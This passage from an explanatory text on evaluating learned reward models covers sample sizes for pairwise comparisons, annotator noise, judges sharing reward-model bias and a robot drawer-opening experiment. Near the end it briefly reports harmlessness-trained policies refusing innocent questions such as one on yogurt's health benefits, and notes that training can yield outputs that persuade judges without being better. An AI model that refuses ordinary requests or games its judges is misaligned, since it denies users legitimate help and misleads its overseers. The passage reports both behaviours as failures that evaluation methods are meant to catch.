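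Suppose the trained policy really wins only 40% of comparisons. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the policies are equally good. The required number of comparisons is about

n = [(1.645 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.842 · √(0.4 · 0.6))/(0.5 − 0.4)]² = 12.35² ≈ 153.

The developer concludes that the trained policy is worse if it wins 66 or fewer of the 153 comparisons. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

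| Trained policy's true win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | 617 |
| 40% | 153 |
| 30% | 37 |
| 20% | 15 |

The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which in practice means using a different prompt for each. It also assumes that the test is run only once. A developer who repeats the test at ten checkpoints has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% per test keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of comparisons needed to 290 per checkpoint.

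A win rate does not measure how much better the preferred answers are. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons by 1 point and loses the other 40% by 5 points is 1.4 points worse on average. A sample of 153 comparisons can also miss rare failures, such as a dangerous answer that appears once in a hundred.

Careless annotators increase the number of comparisons needed but do not reverse the result. If annotators pick the better answer only 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the answers' features, a true win rate of 40% looks like 44%. Detecting that the rate is below 50% then takes 428 comparisons instead of 153.

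### Judges who share the reward model's bias

Mistakes that annotators share with the reward model are more serious, and collecting more labels does not remove them. Suppose the true returns of a set of proposals have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of the returns and have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between learned and true reward is then 0.45. The table shows the results a developer would get if three different annotators ranked pairs, assuming normal distributions.

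| Annotator | Agreement with the reward model | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 65% | 0.45 |
| Makes independent errors of the same size | 56% | 0.20 |
| Makes the same errors as the reward model | 100% | 1.00 |

Independent errors make the planner more cautious than it needs to be, while shared errors make the reward model look perfect.

Bakshi and Bose saw signs of this when they ranked the 100 calibration pairs themselves. One reward model was trained on the first author's labels. When that author also ranked the calibration pairs, the rule made the planner search too hard, and the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs, with an average return of 574. When the second author ranked them, the planner hardly searched, and the robot opened the drawer in every run, with a return of 845.

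Shared bias may not be the whole explanation, because both authors had marked about 70% of the pairs as ties. The remaining pairs were the easy ones, which inflates the measured agreement. After Bakshi and Bose corrected for ties, the first author's rankings also gave 10 successes out of 10, with a return of 822. The experiment involved only two people and one task, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed to the failure.

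A second reward model can be a cheap way to judge the policy's outputs if its errors differ from those of the first. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained to be harmless refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, but a separate one scored them negatively. If both had scored them positively, the second model would not have revealed the error.

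Training can also produce outputs that persuade human judges without being better. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far each drawer had moved, which does not depend on anyone's judgement of the attempt.
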